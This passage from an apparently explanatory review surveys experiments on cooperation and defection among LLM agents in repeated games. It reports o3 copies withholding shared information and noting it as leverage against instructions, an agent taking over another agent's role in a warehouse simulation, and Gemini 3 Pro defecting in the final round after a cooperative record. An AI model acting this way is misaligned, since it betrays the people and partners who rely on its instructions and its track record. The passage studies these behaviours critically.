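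In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the agents could see more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds, and in 21% when it could see the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more regardless of how many past rounds the agents could see.

The content of the record seems to be the main cause. When the experimenters replaced the real history with an equally long invented one full of cooperation, the agents cooperated much more. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, which then stays on the record and provokes more. The drivers' pact can also collapse after one mistake, but the drivers deliberately threaten retaliation to keep everyone off the bridge. The agents seem to have drifted into it, and changing how they reason could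 prevent it. Liu and colleagues trained one small model on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a single game. With the longest memory, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across all four games.

#### A truce in the contest for a prize

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* reports an experiment with the same payoff formula as the contest in which agents use up their resources fighting over a prize. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. With a prize worth 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and nets 0.5. When instructed to consider only the current round, the agents settled at the equilibrium bids. When they had a ten-round goal and some advice, they bid far less. In one run the bids quickly fell to 0.1 and 0.2. If both had bid 0.1, each would have netted 0.9.

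The agents bid low in large part because of the advice. It included an explanation that both would save money if both bid less, and instructions to aim for a "low-bid cooperation state" and to punish an opponent that took advantage. Agents that had a goal spanning several rounds but no such advice changed their choices slowly, and their final choices depended on their starting ones. So the low bids show that these agents could carry out a truce, but not that they would have thought of one without the advice.

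The agents' restraint also depended on how many rounds were left and what they could see. In a related game where agents chose how much to produce, two agents cut back step by step and reached the best joint result in the fifth round, but one began to break the arrangement in the ninth. In larger groups, agents that saw only the total of everyone's choices didn't learn to cooperate, even though the total was all they needed to work out their own payoffs.

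### Does capability help?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that some agents won 84% of the time while the system they shared overloaded in 92% of rounds. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource, and these figures come from the case where it had room for only one. It sounds as though the winners profited by grabbing, but the scoring rule points the other way. When too many agents tried to use the resource, those that tried lost a point and those that held back gained one. Trying could win only in the 8% or so of rounds without an overload. The winners must therefore have earned about nine-tenths of their wins, or more, by holding back. (This is an inference from the scoring rule.)

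The game isn't a social dilemma, because the best choice depends on what the others do and an agent that joins an overload hurts itself. The agents also had little in common with frontier systems. They had no instructions, and their language models were tiny by current standards, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next number in a record of past demand, and outside software turned the prediction into a random choice.

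Johnson found that more sophisticated groups generally overloaded the resource more often when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it could serve more. But the simplest agents, which did best under scarcity, didn't have to predict anything. They tried to use the resource with a fixed probability that the experimenter had set from the resource's true capacity. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the dangers of herding than about intelligence. Johnson also cites an experiment by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

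In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) deliberately removed the conflict between individual and group interests. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks using information that other copies held. Sharing it was free, and the instructions told every agent to maximize the whole group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

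When software answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it was capable of the rest of the work. Without that help, its copies fell short because they withheld information. About 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled the number of tasks they completed. Unlike the drivers, o3 wasn't following an incentive, since it gained nothing by withholding. It seems to have treated the exchange as a negotiation even though it lost nothing by sharing.

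One pair of models doesn't establish a trend. Across the eight models Yadav and colleagues tested, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%. The results support the claim that capability doesn't guarantee cooperation, but not the stronger claim that capability hinders it.

Other experiments also give mixed results. More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall in the energy reserve from 46% to 10% of the level at which the reserve refills fastest, but it made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. In the memory experiments, agents often sustained cooperation better when they chose without reasoning first. In Affonso's study, frontier models mostly cooperated more than small models from the same developer, though the two groups faced partly different opponents.

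Theory gives little reason to expect a single answer. In the server test, agents that reason better about their own share of the computing power request more of it, but in a long repeated game, skill at finding best responses doesn't determine whether a group cooperates or defects.

More capable agents may also notice opportunities that weaker ones miss. In a warehouse simulation by Huang and colleagues, a packing agent lost points whenever it had to wait for the agent that fetched the goods. The software let it fetch the goods itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the other agent's job in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini never did. This probably did no harm, but stepping outside a role would matter more if the role existed to limit what the agent could do.

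### From points to power

Restraint seems to depend on both a model's circumstances and its own tendencies. Gemini Pro competed or cooperated depending on its instructions, and GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell by about 70 percentage points when it could see more of the past. But some models cooperated in nearly every round however much they remembered, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated with anyone. A model's own tendencies probably matter most when the instructions leave the goal open, but in most of these experiments the instructions specified a goal.

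These experiments are a poor test of instrumental convergence. In the energy reserve and the Energy Society, keeping going was already part of the goal rather than a means to another goal. The server test comes closer because its agents needed computing power to produce images or code, but the experimenters had built in the connection between computing power and better output.

The winnings in these games also brought little power. Computing power that an agent gained in one round gave it no advantage in the next, and no player in a prisoner's dilemma could use its points to protect itself from a rival. Defecting in such a game breaks no rule and takes nothing from people, so a model that defects freely might still refuse to acquire resources that its operators had forbidden. Models may also recognize famous games from their training data. Affonso replaced the usual names of the moves with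 random letters, but a model could still recognize a game by its payoffs.

In these experiments, an AI system comes closest to being able to act without fear of retaliation in the last round of a ten-round game. Otherwise cooperative models also differed most in that round. A few points in a game are weak evidence of what a system would do with much more at stake. Still, Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated more often than not for nine rounds, and a partner who judged it by that record would have had no warning of how it would act in the tenth.
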